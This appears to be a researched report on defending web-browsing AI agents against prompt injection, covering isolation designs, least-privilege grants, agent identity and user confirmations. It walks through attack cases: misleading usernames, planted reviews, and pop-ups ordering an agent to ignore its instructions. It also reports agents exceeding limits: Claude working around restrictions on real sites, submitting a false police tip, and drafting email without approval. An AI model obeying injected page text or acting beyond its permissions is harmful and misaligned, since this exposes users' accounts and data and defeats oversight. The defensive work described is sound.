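Unnecessary masking leads to extra questions. Failing to mask a group that needs it is more serious, since the test showed that one unmasked element can be enough for an attack.

### How a restricted answer can still be false

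The limits on answers stop an attacker from adding new actions to the agent's task, but the attacker can still give the agent false information while it does that task. In an example from Nikolić and colleagues, a user asks her agent to add stefan01 to her GitLab project as a developer.

The agent types "stefan" into the member search, and the site returns a list of masked usernames. The agent uses the isolated model to check whether each name is stefan01. An attacker has registered an account with a name such as stefan_i_am_the_right_person, hoping the name will make the isolated model answer yes. If it does, the agent adds the attacker to the project.

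The user's request required every step, and the answer has the correct type. But the attacker now has access to her code and will keep it until she notices. CaMeL has the same limitation, so it adds policies on where data may go.

The attack is difficult because the attacker has to guess that someone will add a Stefan, choose a name that appears in the search results and fit a persuasive message into a username. The researchers found the attack by assuming that the attacker could make the isolated model give any permitted answer, so the finding shows what is possible but not how often it would work. They suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating two yeses as a sign of tampering.

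For an exact match like this one, ordinary code could compare the names without a model. Baya's programs do most of their work that way, and only 11 of 627 sent any website content to a model.

Some judgements require a model, such as deciding whether a review is positive. Asking the model about each review separately limits the damage a malicious review can do. It can falsify the answer about itself but not the answers about the others, so an attacker would need many reviews to change the overall result.

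### INTACT: one element at a time

Another weakness of labels supplied by site owners is that owners don't always know who wrote what on their pages. Iqbal found that browsers credit 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself, and that 86% of the pages he examined had at least one such element. Many of these elements are working controls, including about nine in ten of the text fields and form-submitting elements that third parties had created or changed.

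A defence that relies on the browser's records can also miss untrusted text. Chrome's agent, for example, hides frames from unrelated origins, but a script can write text directly into the main page. *Prismata* (2026) describes a defence that infers labels from a page's structure, which works only if the structure shows who wrote the text.

Iqbal's own defence, INTACT, published in October 2026, records which script makes each change to a page as it loads. Before any of the page's scripts run, it wraps the browser functions they use to create and change elements, so that it can note which script makes each call. If it can't identify the script, it treats the change as untrusted. INTACT also lists what each element can do under the web's own rules. For example, a link can open an address and a text field can accept typing, but a plain paragraph can do neither.

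INTACT then plans the task by showing the model only one page element at a time when the model chooses an action. Suppose the user asks the agent to search a shop's site for paper towels. INTACT divides the page's code into pieces of about 1,500 characters and has a model choose the piece that the task needs. It then goes through the elements in that piece one by one. For the search box, the model outputs an instruction to type "paper towels". For the search button, the model also receives a short log recording that the agent has just typed into a field of the same form, and it outputs a click. The log contains no text from other elements.

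INTACT's code, not the model, attaches each answer to the element the model was looking at. If a note contains instructions for AI assistants to click a different link, the most it can cause is an attempted click on the note itself, which the harness blocks because the note isn't clickable. The harness also prompts the user before acting on any third-party element.

#### Attacks on 1,091 real pages

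Iqbal added one attack to each of 1,091 captured pages and told the model, gpt-6-luna, to follow any instructions it found. The test therefore measured how well the design could contain attacks without relying on the model to resist them. For comparison, an ordinary planner received the whole page at once.

| What the planted text asked for | Attacks | Followed by the ordinary planner | Passed INTACT's planner |
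|---|---|---|---|
| Act on another party's element | 545 | 404 | 8 |
| Use the attacker's own field or button | 546 | 393 | 132 |
| Total | 1,091 | 797 (73.1%) | 140 (12.8%) |

The 140 attacks that got past INTACT's planner would at most have led to a request for the user's consent. The 73.1% figure for the ordinary planner probably understates its weakness, because when Iqbal reran it twice on 20 of the attacks it had ignored, it followed 18 of them at least once.

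Nearly all the attacks that got through used elements the attacker had planted. In 101 cases, the model proposed clicking a "Continue" button, which on its own looks like the next step of a form. When a script had put such elements directly into the page rather than in a frame, about 44% of these attacks passed the planner. In those cases, the user's answer to the consent request is the only remaining protection.

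INTACT did better at keeping data from the attacker. The ordinary planner copied the requested page text into the attacker's field in 345 of 546 cases. INTACT never did, because the model deciding about the field had not received the text. On one German recipe site, however, it correctly guessed the first word of the text, because the attacker's field quoted the start of a sentence that the word completed.

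INTACT protects less against the comment under the news article than against an advertisement, because it treats readers' comments as the newspaper's own content. The comment still could not direct the agent to the mailbox, since its text would reach only the decision about the comment. But if the comment contained a link that looked useful for the task, the agent could click it without asking the user. The test covered only tasks that end in an action on the page, not summaries.

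#### What isolation costs

Iqbal estimates that planning one element at a time, as INTACT does, disrupts 3.7% of tasks. In those tasks, a model acting as judge found the ordinary planner's choices suitable and INTACT's unsuitable. The true figure may be higher, because the estimate excludes tasks where the judge was unsure about either plan. The judge rated 10% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the ordinary planner's, but could not decide on about a third of each planner's plans. It was also the same model as the planner, and none of the plans were run.

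This separation is certain to limit what the agent can do. The planner sees one price at a time, so it cannot compare several flights to find the cheapest. It also works with only the part of the page it has chosen, so it misses anything the task needs elsewhere.

Planning cost about half a cent per task, roughly twice as much as with the ordinary planner, but took a median of 83 seconds instead of 2.5. Iqbal calculates that making many of the model's decisions in parallel would cut this to about 12.5 seconds, but he has not built that version.

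### When the site itself is hostile

These designs differ in what they treat as hostile and in what has to be true for the protection to hold:

| Design | Treats as untrusted | Depends on | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Everything its tools read from outside | Well-chosen policies | Supply a false value that the policy allows |
| Baya | All content that other people put on a site | An honest site operator and correctly built operations | Supply a false value |
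| Untrusted Content Masking | The labelled parts of a page | An honest site operator and complete labels | Make the isolated model give a false answer |
| INTACT | Elements that third parties wrote or changed | An honest site operator and scripts that don't interfere with its records | Get a click on the attacker's own element if the user agrees |

The last three depend on an honest site operator. Nikolić and colleagues consider this a modest requirement because half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations, and because a malicious site is unsafe to visit whatever the agent does. They propose using masking on a list of trusted sites, and detection and similar methods elsewhere.

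However, many attacks on browsing agents begin on a page the attacker owns, such as a fake login page or shop. The attacker wrote the whole page as the site's operator, so there is no third-party text to mask, and the agent would read all of it, just as an undefended agent does. The attacker has no reason to label anything, and labels inferred by a model would mark users' posts but leave the operator's own text visible.

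Website operators who meant no harm to users wrote most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in their web archive. An agent protected by masking would still read these injections.

INTACT would treat every element on a hostile site as the site's own and would act on it without asking the user first. When the model decides about a form field, it has only the user's request, the log of earlier steps and the field itself, so the agent could give away nothing else. A fake shop could collect a card number that the user had included in the request, but not the contents of her mailbox. This limit follows from the design, but Iqbal did not test it. His tests excluded hostile sites and attacks that span several pages.

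Baya avoids unknown sites because its programs can use only the operations that somebody has prepared. This protects the user from fake shops, but it also keeps her from sending the agent to an honest shop that nobody has prepared operations for.

Foerster and colleagues' blind planner depends least on who owns the page, because it writes the plan before the agent sees anything. A hostile site can't add steps to that plan, but it can supply false information at every step. If a user asks the agent to buy a watch and the agent reaches a convincing fake shop, the plan already includes entering her address and paying.

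## Limiting the accounts, sites and actions an agent can use

Limiting an agent's access reduces the user's losses even when a malicious site completely fools the model. If the agent can only spend up to $50 on one card, a fake shop can take at most $50. If the agent is also signed in to the user's email and bank, instructions on the shop's pages may send it to those accounts next.

The principle of least privilege, which dates from the mid-1970s, holds that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake or hijacking and leaves investigators fewer programs to check after a misuse. A companion principle is to refuse access by default, so that the designer has to justify each permission. This is safer because people soon notice and fix a missing permission when the program fails, but may not notice an unnecessary one until an attacker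 uses it. An agent in the user's everyday browser has the opposite default, because it can use every open session.

### A minimal grant for buying a bow tie

Suppose the user asks her agent to order the best-reviewed bow tie from a shop where she has an account. *Prismata*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, uses this task as its main example. The agent's grant, meaning the permissions it holds for the task, can be narrow in five ways:

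| Limit | What the task needs | What a hijacked agent then cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Her account at this shop | Read login codes in her mailbox or message her contacts |
| Sites | The shop's site and its payment page | Fill in a fake login page or open an address on the attacker's server |
| Reading or changing | Read products and reviews; change the basket and place an order | Reply to a review with her card number |
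| Actions | Buy one tie, up to a set price, for delivery to her saved address | Change her password or the delivery address |
| Time | Until the order goes through | Use the account during a later task |

The limits overlap, which helps when one fails. If the agent reaches a page it should not have opened, it still has no mailbox session to take data from. If it is mistakenly allowed to use the shop's messaging feature, it can leak only what the shop account holds.

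Even with these limited permissions, a seller can post fake reviews that may lead the agent to buy the wrong tie. But the worst outcome is a bad purchase at a known price.

### The Rule of Two

Writing out such a grant for every task takes work. In October 2025 Meta, the company that owns Facebook, proposed a much rougher test. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy input.
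- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session. A session here means one run with a fresh prompt, not the browser's signed-in state. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve its actions.

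The name comes from a 2019 guideline for programmers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, which Willison (2025) described in *Chromium Docs*. Chromium code may combine at most two of the following: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta also drew on Willison's three conditions for data theft. Meta's third property is broader than his because it includes changing things as well as sending data out, so it covers deleted files and unwanted purchases.

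Meta gives examples of how an agent can give up or limit one of these properties. A research assistant that reads the open web and fills in forms gives up access to private data (B) by running in an isolated browser without the user's session data. A travel assistant needs both the web and the user's private details, so it limits its external actions (C). It asks the user before booking anything and opens only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it composed itself.

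The bow tie task needs all three properties, because the agent reads strangers' reviews, uses the shop account and places an order. The user could split it into a signed-out run that reads the reviews and returns a product number, and a signed-in run that orders that product. But the second run would probably have to open the product page, which may contain the same reviews. The split reliably keeps the reviews away from the signed-in run only if the shop accepts orders by product number alone.

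Meta also allows an agent to switch properties partway through a task. It might begin by browsing freely without private data, then gain access to internal systems while permanently losing the ability to communicate. This suits tasks that end with reading something private, but not purchases, which end with the agent making a change.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter to its user's security. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Developers still have to decide which systems are sensitive, and an agent can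 hurt somebody without touching the user's sensitive systems, for example by submitting false complaints through a public form.

The rule also doesn't distinguish between degrees of a property. Property B applies equally to an agent with access to one shop account and an agent with access to the user's mail, bank and medical records. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and notes that it does not address an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in an answer.

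Willison sees the poor record of other defences as a strong argument for Meta's blunt rule. He describes a 2025 paper in which researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against injected instructions and similar tricks. Most of these defences had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attackers who kept adjusting their text got past most of them more than 90% of the time, and participants in a 500-person contest defeated them all. The newest models resist much better than the systems in that paper, but in later tests attackers who kept adjusting their text have still succeeded more often than those who used fixed text.

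### Browsing without the user's accounts

The simplest way to keep a browsing agent out of private systems is to have it browse signed out. OpenAI's Atlas browser launched in October 2025 with a logged-out mode, in which the agent could act without using the user's logins. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, recommended this mode for any task that did not require the user's accounts. Stuckey thought the logged-in mode best suited to well-defined actions on very trusted sites, and considered adding ingredients to a shopping cart generally safer than a request to "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed".

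Willison, who quotes this advice, uses signed-out browsers with his own coding agents and calls the idea tried and tested. He objects that the logged-in mode leaves the security decision to ordinary users, which he considers unfair to almost all of them. Atlas has since closed, but OpenAI's cloud browser also starts signed out of all the user's accounts.

A signed-out agent could still do most of the bow tie task. It could read the reviews and give the user a link to the best tie, leaving the payment to her. If a planted review told it to open her mailbox, it would reach a login page and couldn't read her email.

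The agent would still have whatever she had put in her request. If she had mentioned her address or an illness, a hostile page could lead the agent to include that in a URL or a form. The agent could also return a false answer or submit forms on public sites. The protection for a site ends when the user signs in there.

When a task does need an account, the user can limit which accounts the agent can use by running it in a separate browser profile, which has its own cookies, history and saved passwords. If she signs in only to the shop there, the agent has no session for her mail. It also would not read false entries that a hostile link had added to the history of her ordinary profile. Several of Zenity's attacks began with such entries.

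The separate profile needs upkeep because each new errand may add a login, and over time the agent's profile could resemble the user's own. A profile also separates only the browser's data, so an agent that can run programs on her computer under her own user account may be able to open her files. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* warned that an agent deployed this way can impersonate the user and act with her broad access. It suggested confining the agent to a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container.

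Some services let users give the agent its own account. Users can then share a single calendar or folder with it, and the service blocks its access to everything else. The activity log shows which changes the agent made, and users can end its access without changing their own password. A hijacked agent could still damage the shared folder or leak its contents. Many shops offer no way to share part of an account, so this works better for documents and calendars than for shopping.

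### Tokens that do less and expire sooner

When an agent works through a connected app, its access token limits what it can do. NIST lists several common shortcuts that make those limits too wide. Developers often give an agent an API key, a fixed secret that a program sends with each request. The key usually gives access to everything the service offers to programs. Developers also issue long-lived tokens to agents that may run for only a few minutes. Both kinds of secret often end up unprotected in settings files and logs.

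A better token would expire with the task, work at only one service, and permit only the actions the task needs. Ordinary scopes are often too coarse for this, because a scope for placing orders covers any order at any price. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to the OAuth standard, lets an application describe the access it needs in more detail. In principle, the application could request permission for a single payment of up to $40 to the shop that sells the bow tie.

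Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. DPoP, another OAuth extension, ties a token to a secret key held by the software that requested it. The software signs each request with that key, and the service rejects the token if the matching signature is missing, so a thief who has copied the token to another computer cannot use it. NIST says that DPoP can prevent many thefts of this kind and that existing standards allow narrow tokens limited to one service.

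An attacker who hijacks an agent doesn't need to steal its token, because the agent's own software will sign the request for whatever action the model has chosen. At that point, only the token's scope and expiry time limit what the attacker can do, and scopes do not apply when the agent uses a shop's ordinary website through the browser session.

### Passwords the model never receives

Password filling lets an agent log in without giving the model the password. When the agent reaches a login page, ordinary code in the password manager looks up the saved login and enters it. In Chrome, the agent must get the user's permission before signing in through Google Password Manager, according to Parker (2025) in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*.

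If the model never receives a password, a planted comment cannot extract it from the prompt. The code can add further protection by comparing the page's address with the address saved for the login. A password manager that released the Amazon login only on Amazon's own site would not have released it on ebuy.shop, the fake shop in Malla and Siby's test, even if the page had persuaded the model to log in.

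The session after login is still vulnerable. If the agent can edit the delivery address, an attacker can have the bow tie sent elsewhere without the user's password. Filling also fails to protect the password if the agent can open the password manager itself, as it did in Zenity's attack on Comet.

Password filling therefore protects only the password, and the account needs another limit. The shop could ask for the password again before a change of address, or give the agent a session with fewer permissions. The second option requires the shop to know that the visitor is an agent.

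### Giving agents an identity of their own

A shop that receives a user's cookie cannot reliably tell whether the user or her agent sent the request. It therefore cannot give the agent fewer permissions than the user, and its records will attribute the agent's actions to her. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them. A service could then see which agent was acting for which user, check what the user had delegated, and cancel only that delegation.

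Companies can already do much of this for their internal agents. They can use SPIFFE, an open framework, to issue cryptographic identities to running software, and OAuth to delegate rights. NIST also names several newer efforts. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the terms of an authorisation from one agent to the next, so that permissions narrow as agents pass work along. AuthZEN, from the OpenID Foundation, standardises how an application checks with a separate policy system whether to allow a request. WIMSE extends software identities across several systems.

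Limiting what consumers' agents can do is harder, because the shop doesn't control the agent. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at credentials for agents tied to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. NIST also expects people to keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy to use.

The agency began its own project in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how an agent could prove it had authority for a specific action and how to tie its actions back to a person's approval. They planned to start with companies' internal agents, where there is more control, and left agents used by individuals for possible later work. The paper received more than 600 responses.

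In October NIST followed it with ten principles, published as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they apply to consumers as well as companies. An agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the rules on what it may do should be separate from the process by which it decides what to try. The agent should also leave a record that it cannot alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not yet meet every principle. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, showed in November that the agency had released a summary of the comments and was still inviting more. It did not list a finished practice guide. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that US federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

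A hijacked agent presents the same valid credentials as a faithful one, so the service cannot tell from them whose wishes a request reflects, and it will accept any request within the agent's permissions. Biometric Update notes that NIST's answer to this confused deputy problem combines delegation, least privilege, separate policy and access decisions made by fixed rules. Hossen's check, in which the service compares each access request with the user's task, is one way to add an access decision of this kind.

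### Chrome's lists of sites

Chrome can control which sites its agent visits, even if those sites don't recognise agents. Parker, of the Chrome security team, described Google's design in December 2025, shortly before the company launched auto browse.

The model that plans the agent's steps reads web pages, so Google assumes a page may mislead it. A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each proposed action before the browser carries it out. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, and it checks only whether the action serves the user's goal. If it rejects the action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which tries again. After repeated rejections, the agent can hand control back to the user.

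The design also limits the agent to certain origins for each task. A gating function, which likewise does not receive untrusted content, sorts them into two lists:

- On a read-only origin, the agent may take in content but may not click or type.
- On a read-writable origin, it may do both.

Chrome does not pass the model content from embedded frames whose origin is on neither list. A variant of the critic checks whether a new origin is relevant to the task, both when the agent tries to visit it and when a page navigates there by itself. Ordinary code checks that addresses written by the model are already publicly known, as in OpenAI's products.

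If the task is to buy a bow tie, the shop would go on the read-writable list, and a style guide that the agent consults could be read-only. If a planted review leads the planning model to try to open the user's mailbox, the gating function receives the request to buy a bow tie and the proposed mail site, but not the review, so it has a good chance of blocking the visit.

Google had built only part of this design when it published it. The first version tracked only the read-writable list, so it did not yet enforce the separate category for sites that the agent only needs to read. Parker gives no measurements of how often the critic stops an attack or rejects a legitimate step. Google offers outsiders up to $20,000 for showing how to breach the boundaries. Before Google's fixes, Zenity showed that the design did not prevent every attack on Gemini in Chrome.

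A list of origins, however well it is designed, also cannot separate parts of a site that share an origin. A shop's product page, account settings, messaging feature and customer reviews all share one, so once the shop is on the read-writable list, the agent may use all of them. The critic is then the main protection against a planted review that directs the agent to the account settings, and it works from a short description of each click. Iqbal's objection that scripts can write outsiders' text into the site's own document also applies to a rule that hides only frames.

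### Prismata's labels for parts of a page

*Prismata* (2026) sets limits within a page. This is difficult because a model that reads the whole page first also reads the attacker's text, which could mislead it into setting the limits badly.

The solution depends on the tree structure of a web page's code, in which large containers hold smaller ones, down to single buttons and sentences. A path of containers leads from the top of the tree to each button. The path to the "Add to Cart" button might run through the main content area and a product panel. The reviews are in another branch.

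Prismata makes two separate decisions about each element. In the first, a model receives the user's task, the element and its path, and judges whether the task requires the element. If the user asks the agent to buy a tie and a review tells it to reset the user's password, the model does not receive the review when it judges the account settings button, because the review is not on the path to that button. The model finds that buying a tie does not require the button, and Prismata disables it.

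This would fail if the attacker's text were on the path itself, for example if a link sat inside the review. The second decision covers such cases. A model works down the path one level at a time, and at each level it decides who supplied the content before it receives anything further inside. The source can be the site's developer, its users, other businesses such as marketplace sellers, or external suppliers such as advertisers. If a container has the heading "Reviews" or the internal name "review-card", the model labels it as users' content. Everything inside inherits that label, and nothing inside can change it to a more trusted one. The idea comes from Kenneth Biba's 1977 model for protecting data integrity.

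For an element e, the agent receives the lower of the two permissions:

permission(e) = min(scope decision(e), source decision(e)).

An attacker has to corrupt both decisions to gain anything. To do that, they need to place text on the path to the element, with nothing before it to indicate that content from strangers is about to begin.

Another model, which receives only the user's task, decides which sources the agent needs. Cancelling a subscription requires only the developer's content, so Prismata removes the rest from the agent's view. Finding the best-reviewed tie requires reviews, so Prismata keeps them but makes them read-only. Ordinary code then enforces the labels and blocks any click on an element the agent doesn't have permission to click.

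#### How often the page structure helps

The Berkeley researchers checked how often this scheme fit 5,664 real pages, taken from a public web archive and recorded browsing tasks. Language models identified 90,408 paths to untrusted content. Only 1,086 of them, or 1.2%, led to something the agent could click or fill in. In all but 94 of those cases, a heading or another sign came first.

The researchers present the 94 cases as 0.10% of all the paths. They are also 8.7% of the cases in which an attacker's text could sit above a working control, which is the more useful figure because an attacker will look for such places rather than choose at random. Of the 94, 79 were ordinary links, which should open a page without changing anything. On sites that follow this convention, 15 cases remain. Sites do not always follow it, as Trail of Bits showed with a link that signed the user in to the attacker's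 account.

#### Results

The researchers tested Prismata on WebArena, using an agent that ran GPT-5.4-mini and three kinds of hostile pop-up. One offered a false shortcut, another announced that the task was already complete, and the last told the agent to ignore its instructions. An attack succeeded if the agent interacted with the planted content, for example by clicking its link. The percentages are averages over three runs of the experiment:

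| Attack | Attack success, without → with Prismata | User's task completed, without → with Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.9% → 26.6% |
| False shortcut | 63.9% → 2.1% | 11.2% → 24.4% |
| False completion notice | 92.5% → 0.0% | 2.3% → 24.8% |
| Order to ignore instructions | 100.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 19.9% |
| Average of the three attacks | 85.5% → 0.7% | 4.5% → 23.0% |

The drop in attack success is large, but pop-ups are a favourable test for Prismata. They imitate advertisements, which most tasks do not require, so Prismata can remove them completely. An attack hidden in a review that the task requires would stay on the page, where the agent would read it. The test also counts a single click as a successful attack, which makes the undefended agent look worse than it would if success required real damage.

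In the WASP benchmark, attacks try to change the email address on the user's account. The undefended agent failed only once in 21 attempts, even in its weakest setting, so Prismata had little to improve. The researchers also let attackers refine their text over several rounds. The three attacks then succeeded on 65% to 100% of 20 tasks without Prismata and on none with it. By the calculation used for Anthropic's browser results, zero successes in 20 tasks is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

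The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 29.9% to 26.6%, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The agent was weak to begin with, so it is uncertain how much a stronger one would lose.

The six models tested were compared with an expert who labelled 20 pages by hand, which took about an hour per page. All six scored above 93% for precision, the share of the elements they let through that the expert would also have let through. The remaining errors matter because one wrongly permitted button could be enough for an attack. The most cautious model, GPT-5.4-nano, reached 98.7% precision, but it hid about 17% of the elements that the expert would have kept.

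Across 20 tasks, Prismata raised the cost of model calls from $1.11 to $1.62, with heavy reuse of earlier labels. The total time spent on model calls rose about two and a half times, although some calls can run in parallel. The system covers only text, so an agent that works from screenshots would need a different version. Like the masking designs, it assumes that the site operator is honest.

### Who decides what the task requires

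All of these limits depend on someone specifying what the task requires, which users rarely do in their requests. "Buy me the best-reviewed bow tie" doesn't mention a price or whether the agent may use the saved card, accept a substitute from another seller, or create an account at a second shop if the first has sold out. "Review my emails and take whatever actions are needed" could justify almost any action.

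Administrators can limit ordinary software more easily, because a program that prints invoices will do the same things tomorrow, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it goes. In the parcel example, the user may not know which courier has her parcel until the agent reads the email. Booth and colleagues pose the open question of how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment.

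The user could specify the agent's access herself. She knows what she wants it to do, but she would have to translate that into origins, scopes and permissions. People make mistakes when they have to make security decisions in unfamiliar terms, and many would allow everything.

A model could set the agent's permissions from the user's request before the agent reads any page, as the policy model in Prismata does, so that text strangers put on those pages cannot influence the decision. But the model has to predict what the sites will require. If it grants too few permissions, the agent can get stuck, for example at an unexpected payment page, while an attacker can use any that the task didn't need.

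The third way is to expand the agent's access during the task, as Chrome does when its planning model proposes a new origin. This lets the agent reach the courier's site even though the courier's name appears only in the email. However, an attacker can plant a note that gives a plausible reason to visit another site. Google keeps the note itself away from the gating function, which protects that function from commands in the note. But the gating function still evaluates requests from a planning model that has processed the note, and a false courier's site could look as relevant to the parcel as the real one.

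So some of the information needed to set the limits well is on pages that an attacker may have written. Setting the limits before the agent reads those pages keeps the attacker from influencing them, but it also means setting them without that information. The balance depends on the task. The missing information matters little for a purchase from a named shop but a lot for open-ended research across unknown sites. Such research seldom needs the user's accounts, though, so browsing signed out suits it well.

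### Attacks that stay within the grant

Some attacks use only the actions that the agent's task requires, so even perfectly chosen permissions don't prevent them. Prismata's threat model excludes fake reviews for this reason. An agent asked to buy the best-reviewed tie must be able to read reviews and buy a tie, so a seller who fakes reviews needs no extra permission. The researchers regard such fraud as a problem for the sites' moderators, one that affected human shoppers long before agents existed. The attack on the GitLab project, in which an attacker with a misleading username received an invitation meant for stefan01, also needed no extra permission.

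Tasks that require more access expose the user to more risk. An agent that answers the user's email must be able to read and send messages, which is enough to meet all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. Narrower permissions can help, such as letting the agent reply only to people who have already written to the user, though that includes the attacker if the attack arrived by email. If the agent can open only the message it is answering, the attacker can steal little.

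Least privilege helps most when a task needs only a small part of the user's access. An agent summarizing a news article needs no account, so an attacker who hijacks it through a comment on the article gains almost nothing. Managing a whole mailbox requires almost as much access to it as the user has, so security depends more on other defences.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Limits on access also contain accidental harm. NIST warns that agents with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and delete entire datasets. A spending cap restricts the loss if a shopping agent misreads a page, just as it would in a theft.

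On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. US government agencies ran some of these sites. In most cases, Claude ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

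Limiting an agent's accounts is not enough. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The police system marked it as spam. Submitting a false tip requires no access to a user's private data, so keeping the agent out of the user's mailbox would not have helped. A rule that let the agent read sites but submit nothing outside the test would have prevented the tip.

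Developers should account for workarounds when building these limits. NIST notes that an agent pursuing a goal may exploit weaknesses or pick up forgotten credentials to widen its access, even under strict permissions. An agent can easily work around a prompt telling it to stay on a shop's site, but a browser that refuses to load any other site is much harder to get past, provided the agent cannot change the browser's settings.

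## Asking the user before risky actions

Even a tightly limited agent must be able to order the bow tie, and a planted review may have influenced its choice. The last chance to catch this is to show the user the order and ask her to confirm it. Designers put such confirmations before steps that are hard to undo or that extend her authority: purchases, messages in her name, sign-ins, access grants and transfers of data between sites. SOPGuard's warnings and INTACT's consent requests are confirmations too, so both defences depend partly on her answers.

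### What products ask about

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 agents from material public by the end of 2025, without testing them. ChatGPT Agent, which works on websites from inside ChatGPT, needed the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. Perplexity's Comet worked on its own once it had a task, and the user could not easily intervene until it finished. Perplexity has since made Comet ask the user more often.

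The vendors' help pages from the summer of 2026 are more specific. The table is based on OpenAI's page about site tools, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and Google's page about auto browse.

| Product | Asks the user before | Refuses or hands back to the user |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's built-in browser | Using a site, sharing personal information, buying, deleting data, changing account permissions, sending messages | Entering passwords |
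| Claude in Chrome | Granting authorisations, changing permission settings, entering sensitive information | Purchases, new accounts, permanent deletions |
| Gemini in Chrome | Starting a task, sending messages, changing data, submitting forms, opening sites with sensitive financial or health data | Final payments, terms of service, new accounts |

These lists are partly goals rather than guarantees. Google writes that Gemini "aims to" ask and warns that it may complete a purchase without permission. Anthropic says that Claude needs explicit permission for the three actions in its row in every mode, but it also offers a mode in which Claude never pauses to ask, and it does not explain how the two are compatible. The newer side panel defaults to auto mode, in which Claude asks less often. OpenAI's Codex extension has a setting that removes the confirmation for each new website but no such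 setting for browsing history, so Codex asks for that every time.

For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents by hand in May and June 2026. In chat mode, ChatGPT asked them to approve every action that a permission covered. In agent mode, it opened Gmail in a remote browser without asking, and they found no way to set permissions for that browser. Claude's chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even though that action was set to "Needs approval". When they questioned it, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. Vendors change these products often, so the findings may be out of date, but they show that an agent may not behave as its permission settings indicate.

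### What a request has to show

Suppose the comment under the news article leads the agent to try to forward one of the user's emails to a stranger. If the approval request reads only "Allow the agent to continue?", she has no reason to refuse. She needs to know the action (sending an email), the destination (the stranger's address), the data (the text of her email) and who proposed the step (someone other than her).

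OpenAI's confirmations cover the first three. Before ChatGPT shares sensitive information, it lists what it will share, where and why, and it asks again even if the user has already approved the site or the task. OpenAI also has a rule that text on a website cannot authorise a sensitive action. That rule limits what the agent may do, but the user can't learn from it where the idea for an action came from.

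The fourth item is the hardest to supply, because the model may misreport whether it followed the user's request or the comment. Code can give partial evidence by checking whether the recipient's address appears in the user's request and by naming the site the data came from, as SOPGuard does. A missing address doesn't prove an attack, since the courier in the parcel task also appears only in an email, but it would give the user a reason to check the action more carefully.

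An approval request can be accurate without telling the user what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 incident reports about agents that work with files, found 31 cases in which the approval prompt showed a command instead of its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the file contains. For a browsing agent, the equivalent would be a request to click element 1582. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared about whether they could undo an action and find out afterwards what had happened.

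### Why people approve the rare harmful request

Suppose an agent sends the user 18 approval requests a day, and one in 1,000 is harmful. She will see a harmful request about once every eight weeks. If she approves everything unread, she will be right 99.9% of the time and will have no sign that the habit is a mistake until harm is done. If each request takes eight seconds to read, she would have to read harmless requests for more than two hours to catch one harmful one.

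Few people would do that consistently. If she reads a share r of the requests and recognises a share d of the harmful ones that she reads, the chance that she approves a harmful request is

1 − r × d.

If a user reads one in five confirmation requests and recognises four in five of the harmful ones she reads, the chance that she misses a harmful request is 1 − 0.2 × 0.8, or 84%.

The 18 questions and the eight seconds come from an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people with no professional software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading her bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

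The participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the requests for those seven actions. Some approvals were sensible enough. For example, 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But 35% let the assistant read private messages, and 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

A second group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing from "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the assistant later asked, they approved 66.8% of the actions they had not requested, including 24 of 56 that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Yan could not determine why this group approved more than the first. They felt about as much in control as the others did.

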